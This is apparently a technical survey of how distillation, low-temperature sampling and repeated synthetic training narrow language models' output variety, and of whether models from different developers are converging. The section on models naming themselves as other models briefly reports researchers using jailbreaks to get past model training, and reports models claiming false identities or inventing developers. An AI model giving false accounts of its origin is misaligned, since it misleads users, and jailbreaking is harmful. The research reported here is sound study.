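Suppose a teacher answers a question in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1 to avoid careless text. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.7, the three answers make up about 69%, 26% and 5% of the training text. If a student learns those proportions exactly and then teaches another student at the same temperature, they become 79%, 19% and 2%. After five rounds the most common answer has 98%. (This is exact for one-token answers. In longer answers, the same sharpening happens at every token.)

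Some developers also keep only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. With a total of 90%, the third answer disappears in a single round. Xie and Hu (2026) warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that low temperatures and tight cut-offs both remove rare outputs from a corpus before the next model trains on it.

### Keeping only top-rated answers

Suppose 70% of a teacher's correct solutions use algebra and 30% use a diagram, and the grader scores algebra slightly higher. If the developer samples four correct solutions per problem and keeps the top-rated one, they keep a diagram solution only when all four use diagrams, which happens 0.8% of the time. Keeping every correct solution would preserve the 70/30 split.

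A student can lose variety even when different answers earn equal rewards. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) simulates a student whose teacher is a copy of itself that has seen one of the student's own correct answers. Two groups of answers earned the same reward, but the student ended up producing only the group it had slightly favoured at the start. That group supplied more of the correct examples, so training made the student favour it even more. Penalising the student for moving away from its original distribution didn't prevent this, though the same penalty did preserve both groups under RL. The simulation used a simple curve with four peaks, so it shows the mechanism but not how strong the effect is in a language model.

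### Small samples and single solutions

An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from 100 samples about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). When it does appear, it makes up at least 1% of the samples, so its average share over many sets of samples is still 1%. But a student trained on samples without the answer seldom produces it. Xie and Hu note that if each round trains only on samples from the previous one, a single answer eventually replaces all the others. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so even an answer that started at 10% would replace the others one time in ten.

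Most reasoning datasets have only one solution or a few per problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) studies what this does at points where several next steps look equally good. In its puzzles, equations formed two branches, and only one led to the target variable. The training solutions took the right branch without explaining why. With more passes through the data, the student's accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in many attempts rose and then fell. It had become confident at the fork even when it chose the wrong branch. When the researchers wrote the solutions backwards from the target, there was no branch to choose, and students trained on them became nearly perfect and stayed that way.

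Training a student on one solution per problem still leaves some variety in its answers. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, a model fine-tuned this way had a solution coverage of 0.471, compared with 0.268 for the same base model late in RL training.

### Reverse KL in a small student

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

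$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

In the earlier example with the train, the bus and the camel, the teacher's entropy is 0.74. Student A, which forward KL favours, has an entropy of 1.05, and student B, which reverse KL favours, has 0.36.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has, on average over its training data,

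$$\bar H(\text{student}) = \bar H(\text{teacher}) + \bar D_{KL}(\text{teacher} \parallel \text{student})$$

A student too small to match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. Reverse KL usually makes the student more certain instead, but this isn't guaranteed. In a simplified model, reverse KL lowered the student's entropy until the teacher became too hard to match, then raised it. The researchers did not see this rise, on average, in their experiments with real language models.

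In on-policy distillation, either reverse KL or the student-written text could cause the narrowing. To separate their effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers into a pretrained 0.6-billion-parameter student. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whichever model wrote the text. Using the student's text raised entropy, but this effect was two to three times smaller. They ran each setting only once, though the pattern was the same for every teacher.

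A student can lose much of its teacher's range of answers. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that entropy was at least 1 at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens, but at only 6.8% of the tokens of a student trained with reverse KL.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more good answers. Student A gets much of its extra entropy from giving the camel a probability of 20%.

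### Calculating Pass@k

If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the average of these chances over all the questions in a test.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which accuracy and Pass@k rank two models differently. One model solves two questions 90% of the time and a third question 0.3% of the time. The other solves each of the three half the time. The first model is more accurate, at 60% compared with 50%, but its Pass@256 is about 85%, while the other's is practically 100%.

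In practice p is unknown. If c of n attempts at a question are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, the estimated Pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula gives 67% with p = 0.2, and it underestimates Pass@5 on average.

With many attempts, a model may also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked a base model's reasoning by hand on 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

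### Whether distillation widens the set of solvable problems

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (RL) raised accuracy but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's text did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

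Kim and colleagues asked where that gain came from. They compared DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with one they trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, using only problems the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek's student had a Pass@256 of 70.0%. The base model scored 56.7% and didn't improve with 512 attempts. The student Kim and colleagues trained was more accurate than the base model, but its advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew.

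It also failed to solve some of the hardest problems that the base model could solve. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, their student never solved 7, while DeepSeek's student never solved 2. Some of this is luck, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time. But luck alone doesn't explain the difference between the two students.

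Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because DeepSeek's student trained on about 800,000 samples and theirs on fewer than 30,000. A fairer test would keep the amount of data the same and change only whether the data included problems the student couldn't solve.

Later experiments with on-policy distillation point both ways:

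| Teacher | Student | Signal | Test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text | AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Token scores | AIME 2026 | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Token scores | AIME 2024–26 | 73 of 90 | 65 of 90 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Token scores | AIME 2024–26 | 73 of 90 | 63 of 90 |

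The last two rows come from *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Distillation raised the student's success rate on most problems it could already solve, by an average of 22.6 points with JustRL and 14.7 with DeepScaleR. But the researchers found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. They gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at problems that only the distilled student had solved in 256, and checked the solutions by hand. The distilled students didn't get the extra attempts, so the drop from 73 probably overstates what they lost.

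DeepScaleR and JustRL are both the student after further RL. If RL mostly makes a model better at what it can already do, these teachers had few new solutions to pass on. That premise is disputed, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. When Tang and Yang gave the teacher a skill the student clearly lacked, the student solved 88% of new branching calculations within 32 attempts.

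The student's size matters too. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 0.6-billion-parameter student that reasoned at length lost 22 problems it could solve before and gained 9. The 1.7-billion-parameter student lost 11 and gained 3.

### Repeated rounds and model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* how a model can lose parts of the original data when each generation trains on the previous one's output. They called this model collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later work ties its severity to strong assumptions. The most important is that each generation's text replaces the earlier data.

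Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data each round with adding to it. In linear regression, if each model trains only on the previous model's output, squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round's data is added to everything before it, the error stays below a fixed limit, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data and the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/n². After ten rounds, replacing the data gives ten times the first round's error, while accumulating it gives at most about 1.5 times.

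Keeping human data also limits the effect of low temperature. Suppose that in every round, half the training text has the original 60/30/10 split and the latest student writes the other half at temperature 0.7. The student loses some variety at first, but the proportions settle at about 70/23/6 instead of drifting towards a single answer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in use. Three of them give different verdicts on the same regression experiment:

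| Definition of collapse | Data accumulates | Data replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in error | Yes | Yes |
| Error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Variation shrinks to nothing | No | No |

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions of collapse. The most relevant for a developer worried about variety is the disappearance of rare data, which leaves a model able to handle only common cases. This can happen even when the average error stays within limits.

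Keeping the original data also depends on having enough of it. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that communities with little text in their language are most at risk, because they can't afford to collect the fresh data that would prevent collapse.

Several models training on one another's text may lose variety more slowly than one model training on its own. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports this, but the amount of protection probably depends on how the models differ. If five models each give an answer 1% of the time and each draw 100 samples, that answer is missing from all five sets less than 1% of the time, but one model drawing 500 samples would do equally well. Low temperature is harder to offset because it makes every model give its most likely answer more often. Mixing the models' text helps with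 this only if their most likely answers differ, which depends on how alike models from different developers have become.

### Measuring variety before and after training

A developer can sample the student before and after training, using the same prompts, temperature and number of attempts, and compare distinct answers, entropy and Pass@k.

Counting distinct final answers or methods works best, since a student can reword one solution many times. Cui and colleagues instead measured how close each answer was to its nearest neighbours. Answers became more alike even in a successful run, and much more alike in a failed one, where by the end 99.4% of answers hit the length limit and 38% were badly repetitive.

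Entropy is easy to record during training. With hard labels, the developer can often estimate it from the loss, because Zucchet and Linderman's equation implies that the two are equal once training has converged. They confirmed this on the OLMo 2 models. But restoring entropy doesn't necessarily restore lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised an RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its Pass@k was still lower.

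Pass@k requires answers that the developer can check, and it can stay at 100% even if every attempt uses the same method. The developer should look separately at questions the student rarely solved before training, because gains on easy questions can hide losses on these. The developer should also count unfinished answers, which can lower Pass@k even if the student can solve the problem.

### Varied solutions and prompts

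Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training on several solutions to the same problem helps. Half of their training solutions were in prose and half in Python. Pass@k fell only slightly during training when each problem came with both kinds of solution. When each problem came with only one kind, Pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply, even though the overall mix was the same.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected solutions by the steps they take. They labeled each step using simple rules, then picked solutions whose patterns of steps were far apart. They fine-tuned one version of OLMo3-7B on varied solutions and another on similar solutions from the same collection, then trained both with the same RL. On types of puzzle left out of fine-tuning, Pass@8 was 16.9 points higher with varied solutions. Of the questions that only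 one version solved, the version trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 and the other solved 53.

Deliberately similar solutions are a weak baseline, so most developers would gain less than 16.9 points. But the method also beat random selection on three public datasets. The method doesn't require several teachers. When one model wrote every solution, choosing varied ones raised average Pass@8 on ten maths tests by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

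Varying the solutions helped more than varying the prompts. With the same number of training examples, a 4-billion-parameter student scored about 18 points higher on Pass@64 on new puzzles when its solutions came from twelve teachers instead of one. Increasing the number of puzzle types from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point with twelve teachers.

Accuracy also improved, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that random mixtures of teachers did worse than the best single teacher. The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured their students after RL, which benefits from a student that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A developer who stops after distillation can't assume the same gain. RL may also undo some of the variety, since *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* found that the model's answers became concentrated again during RL even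 after varied fine-tuning.

A student can also write its own varied data. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model writes several different solutions to a problem while seeing its earlier attempts. The model is then fine-tuned on each solution paired with the problem alone, so it learns to produce any of them on a first attempt. This raised the success rate within 100 or more attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three coding tests, even though the solutions were not checked for correctness.

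Some lost variety can be recovered without retraining. Nguyen and colleagues picked the first token of each answer at random from the fine-tuned model's eight most likely first tokens. This recovered much of the lost Pass@k and worked better than raising the temperature, so training had probably suppressed the other solutions without erasing them.

### Losses that preserve variety

Forward KL is the simplest replacement for reverse KL, but a developer can also blend the two. Zucchet and Linderman tested blends in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information about the task. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under an even blend. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, because each loss of variety carried over to the next teacher. Using a slow-moving average of the student's weights as the teacher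 prevented this. As long as entropy didn't collapse, these choices changed accuracy by only a few points.

Another approach changes how the loss compares tokens. KL divergence treats "sofa", "couch" and "apple" as three unrelated options. *WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that penalizes moving probability from one token to another, with a smaller penalty for tokens of similar meaning. A student that says "couch" where the teacher would say "sofa" is therefore penalized less than one that says "apple". When a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model was distilled into one of 0.1 billion, this loss gave a better balance of quality and variety than the other losses. However, GPT-2 is a very old model, and variety was measured by how little wording a model's answers shared, which doesn't show whether the student kept different ways of solving a problem.

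## Testing whether model families are becoming alike, and whether distillation is the cause

Using several teachers protects variety only if the teachers differ, and recent studies suggest that models from different developers often answer similarly. Distillation may be the cause, but the models may also be unusually alike because they learned from the same web pages, or only look alike because they were answering the same request. To tell these apart, a developer needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be anyway, and then what explains any similarity beyond that.

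### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, October 2025). The study had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", with each model answering each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. It then compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

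The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, and its advert for phone cases shared whole phrases with GPT-4o's. A single model's 50 answers to the same request also had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, but it would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers.

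In the most striking example, two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Both were Qwen models from Alibaba, so the example shows similarity between models from one developer. Jiang and colleagues suggested that shared data pipelines or contamination from model-written text might have caused the similarity they found, but they didn't test the cause and left the question to later work.

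### How similar two different ideas are

Jiang and colleagues gave one baseline, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them.

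Their alternative uses pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. They obtained answers from 43 of the original models and sorted them by idea in two ways, once with a language model that read the text and once by grouping the embeddings:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
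| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs, as first published | not given | 61% |

A pair with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, can therefore score above 0.8, which the original paper treats as a sign of convergence. The published pairs still pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some effect remains.

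That remaining effect says little about likeness between developers, however, because the 61% comes from pairs of answers written by the same model. For different models, the relevant figures are the averages of 0.71 to 0.82. The least similar models are about as far apart as two different ideas usually are, and the most similar are only about 0.1 closer. (This is a rough comparison, since it sets averages against medians.)

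The count of eight models also lacks a proper comparison. If the 50 most similar answers were drawn at random from the pool, they would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has worked out how many models to expect if all 25 really were different.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the most famous result, that metaphors about time form just two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found more than two groups with every clustering method they tried. But a river appeared in 80.5% of these answers and in 90.2% of the original data, where weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The two-cluster description was wrong, and the answers look more concentrated than it implied.

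Some of the variety in the newer data comes from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

Neither team compared the models with people. Writers have described time as a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may only reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers, but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

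The same gap weakens other studies. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) found similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.88 between model families' treatments of proverbs, and linked this to the hivemind effect. But a proverb has an agreed meaning, so two people explaining it separately would probably score high too.

### Shared errors in more capable models

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that models are becoming alike than similar prose or shared correct answers, since good models ought to agree on what is right. Goel and colleagues used CAPA, their chance-adjusted similarity score, to compare 130 models from a public leaderboard on two multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to the others in its group. More accurate models had more similar errors. The pattern held within individual subjects and was stronger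 among models trained to follow instructions.

This trend is across ability, not time, so it supports the claim of growing similarity only if each new generation follows the same trend. Tracking the same developers' models over several years would test that directly.

Faulty tests could also produce some of the trend. Suppose 5 questions in 100 have a wrong answer marked as correct, every model gives the truly correct answer to those five, and errors on the other 95 are independent. Two models that each score 60% would have an error consistency of only 0.08, because the five faulty questions account for just 5 of each model's 40 recorded errors. If both scored 90%, it would rise to 0.47, because the same five questions would be half of each model's errors. Goel and colleagues chose tests that the best models hadn't saturated, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

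Plausible wrong options could have a similar effect. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly, so when two models both get a four-option question wrong, they should choose the same option a third of the time. If one wrong option attracts 80% of errors and the other two attract 10% each, the models will match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) without having influenced each other. As models improve, they may stop choosing the implausible options, so that more of their remaining errors fall on the same plausible one.

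### Forecasts and estimates

A forecasting study seems to show even stronger likeness. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each event is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro cites earlier work reporting correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

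The calculation has a flaw, which is that both errors contain the same outcome. Take two forecasters who ignore the question and independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\text{Var}(\text{outcome}) + \text{Var}(\text{forecast})} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} = 0.86$$

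This is higher than any figure in the study, although the forecasters have nothing in common. The problem is serious here because the models forecast poorly. Their mean squared errors were 0.21 to 0.25 on the questions they probably hadn't seen, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The human figure doesn't settle the matter because it comes from different questions. A simple check would be to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, since the outcome is constant within each group.

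The correlation isn't good evidence that the models share a peculiar bias, but it still matters to someone who wants to average the three forecasts, because shared errors don't cancel, whatever their source.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, dealt with a version of this problem when they gave 15 open models 529 questions that can only be answered by rough estimation. They measured each error in powers of ten. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself would make their errors correlate. After they removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme values, the correlation between two models' errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

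This is the strongest evidence here that the arithmetic of the test doesn't fully explain why models share errors, but it doesn't identify the other causes. For example, a misleadingly worded question could lead every model, and every person, to the same wrong answer.

### Why the answer depends on the baseline

The conclusion of each of these studies depended on how the researchers assumed independent models would behave. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. The usual baseline considers only the models' overall accuracy. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Even if their errors are independent within each half, their error consistency over the whole test is 0.30, because both do worse on the hard questions.

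To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It predicts the chance that model j gets item i right:

$$P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \Phi(a_i\,\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as its own item, so the baseline also accounts for tempting wrong options. They subtracted each prediction from the actual result and measured how strongly these differences correlated between models.

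They applied this to 72 models on one leaderboard and 451 on another. Under the accuracy-only baselines, including the one from Goel and colleagues, most pairs of models agreed more than expected. When the baseline also accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether difficulty was driving their trend. They concluded that it wasn't, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But this check may have missed an effect like the one in the example above, where similarity is zero on both the easy and the hard questions and the apparent similarity comes from mixing them.

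The new baseline can also hide real similarity, especially when all the models being compared are alike. It estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model shares a misconception, the method counts their shared error as a sign that the question is hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement fell to noise, but those same models looked alike again once other developers' models were added.

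No baseline avoids the problem entirely. Jo and colleagues prove that, with enough hidden factors, a baseline of independent models can reproduce any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance what the baseline should account for, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

On the larger leaderboard, they did find similarity that they didn't expect a richer baseline to explain. The models formed two clusters, which corresponded better to where the models came from, including who contributed them and which family or development pipeline they belonged to, than to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. So models with a common origin behave alike, but this doesn't show that distillation is the cause, because a common origin can mean shared weights, shared data or a shared teacher.

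### Rival causes of convergence

Shared training text is the simplest explanation, other than distillation, for why models become alike. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models, including language models, and varied how much training data each pair shared. The models' internal representations became more alike as the overlap grew. Giving the models more similar tasks had the same effect, and the effect was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped.

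Models trained on identical data can still differ, though. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained three models of different sizes from scratch on the same text. A classifier could still tell which one wrote a passage 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did much better with models from different families.

The clearest evidence that pretraining matters comes from models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three such models to complete a metaphor about time. A plain prompt produced varied answers, but when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", each model strongly favoured one answer. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and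 language to a bridge.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples that added one new metaphor for each topic. When the new metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

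Their own results don't support the second half of that conclusion. The model did learn the unlikely metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. A teacher that writes hundreds of thousands of training examples will repeat its usual images far more often than that. The experiment suggests that distillation could spread a teacher's habits, most easily where the student already has similar ones.

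Models may also grow alike because they all describe the same world. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that separate research groups had trained on text in different languages (English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian). The models' internal representations of sentences with the same meaning lined up. In a related set of models, the match grew closer with more training data. There is no obvious way a shared teacher's text could have caused this likeness, but similar internal representations don't necessarily lead to the same mistakes.

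Preference tuning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, could push developers' models towards the same style. It does narrow the range of some models' answers. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the tuned Qwen3-14B gave ten sampled answers with the same meaning to 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. But a tuned Mistral model also scored 1.0%, so the effect depends on how the model is tuned. Two models can also each become narrower without becoming more alike, if each repeats a different answer. Fortier and colleagues found that most of the similarity among a model's answers was already present before preference tuning began.

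Many developers build on Qwen or Llama, so shared starting weights must make some models alike. But they can't be the whole explanation, because among the 15 models Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, pairs from the same family didn't have detectably more similar errors than pairs from different families. The result is also evidence against the idea that a developer's own training recipe causes most of the shared error.

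Distillation remains a plausible cause, but these studies can't isolate its effect. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers so that distillation within a company wouldn't distort their trend. But models can also be distilled from another developer's model. Stanford, for example, trained Alpaca on text from an OpenAI model. The trend could therefore have arisen with or without distillation.

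The causes also overlap, because shared web text includes chatbot answers, so training on it involves some unintended distillation. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other base models to settle on a favourite, and suggested that its pretraining data might have included more assistant-style text. Models trained only on text from before chatbots became common would help separate the two causes.

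### Models that name themselves as other models

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation by asking models who had made them, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. In 32% of the answers where Qwen-Max clearly claimed a false identity, the name it gave was related to Claude.

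Such an answer doesn't prove that a model was distilled, because a model can learn the name from other sources. Chatbot conversations on the web often include an assistant saying that OpenAI made it. A model can also invent an identity when pressed. When Lee and colleagues asked who had developed "PersonGPT", which doesn't exist, Llama, Gemini and GPT all made up an answer.

A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs, because this test partly measures how thoroughly a developer corrected what the model says about itself. Microsoft openly used GPT's outputs to train Phi-4, yet Phi-4 didn't get the highest score. It usually said that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI, probably because its developers had chosen the relevant training data carefully. A small amount of later training can also remove the evidence. The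 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 claimed a false identity in 28.8% of trials as a base model and 8.2% after instruction tuning. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 21.1% to zero.

The researchers' other measure avoids this problem by using a judge model to rate how similar two models' answers are, from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models resembled GPT-4o more than Llama or Claude did. To validate the score, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and its score rose. But they tested the model on its own training data, so the result shows that the score can detect copying but doesn't show that a high score means copying took place.

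The study's own figures include a better check, because they cover some pairs whose relationship is known. All of these scores come from the same collection of maths problems:

| Model | Compared with | Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Student and teacher | 3.78 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | Student and teacher | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Different developers | 3.73 |
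| OpenAI o1 | OpenAI o1-preview | Same developer | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1-preview | Different developers | 4.68 |

The known students resembled their teacher about as much as Llama resembled GPT-4o, or less. Yet Llama had the lowest similarity to GPT-4o of any model on these problems, and the researchers interpreted its overall score as a sign of little distillation. R1 also resembled o1-preview more than OpenAI's later version did. Small differences between rows mean little because the rows use different reference models, but a measure of distillation should at least give known students higher scores than models with no known connection to the reference model. This measure seems mainly to capture whether two models present their answers in the same way.

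### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether distillation makes models alike, researchers would have to control which teacher each student is trained on. They could train students from several developers on the same prompts, once with a single shared teacher and once with a different teacher for each student. If distillation makes models alike, the students should have more errors in common after training with the shared teacher than after training with different ones.

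A fuller version would pair every student with every teacher. With four students and four teachers, this gives 16 trained models and 120 pairs to compare:

| Pairs of trained models | What they share besides the prompts | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different students, different teachers | Nothing new | 72 |
| Different students, same teacher | The teacher | 24 |
| Same student, different teachers | Starting weights | 24 |

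The effect of a shared teacher is the difference in CAPA between the 24 pairs that have one and the 72 that share only the prompts. Every pair answers the same test, so hard questions, tempting wrong answers and faulty answer keys affect both groups about equally. The pairs with different teachers serve as the baseline, which largely removes the argument over baselines. The same design also shows whether starting weights matter more than teachers.

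The teachers should be about equally accurate and write answers of similar length, or differences in accuracy or length could be mistaken for effects of lineage. Each student should get its own samples from its teacher, so that two students of the same teacher don't become alike just by memorising the same sentences. Another group of students, trained on human-written answers to the same prompts, would show how much likeness comes from sharing prompts alone.

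The researchers would also need several runs for each combination. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that students of one teacher disagree more when the teacher's outputs are noisier. A single student per combination could therefore understate or exaggerate the teacher's influence. Yang and colleagues needed 56 GPU-hours for one 7-billion-parameter student, so three runs for each of the 16 combinations, or 48 runs, would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, which a university laboratory could easily manage.

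*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the closest published test. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which come from different developers, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models' answers apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning and 59.8% of the time afterwards, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

That is good evidence that distillation can make models write alike. It doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, because the classifier may have relied on phrasing and layout. In a contrasting test, a classifier told two fine-tuned models apart 98.9% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that each model had kept the characteristics of its own fine-tuning data. But the experiments on overlapping data suggest that training on any shared set of examples, including one written by people, might make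 models alike in much the same way.

None of these designs would measure the effect of chatbot text that enters pretraining data by accident. To test that, researchers could pretrain small models on web text mixed with different amounts of writing from the same chatbot or from different ones, and again compare the models' errors.

Much of the training needed to test deliberate distillation has already been done. Yang and colleagues trained 55 teacher–student combinations on the same maths problems but reported only the students' accuracy. The 55 trained models form 110 pairs with the same teacher and different students, and 1,100 pairs that differ in both. If the students' individual answers still exist, comparing their errors would require no new training. The range of developers is narrow, however, because at least three of the five students are Qwen models.

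## Testing for traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can also inherit a trait that appears nowhere in its training text, which researchers call subliminal learning. For example, a teacher that prefers owls writes text on an unrelated subject, and a student trained on that text comes to prefer owls too. Developers can't rule this out by reading the data, so they have to test the student.

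### The number-sequence experiment

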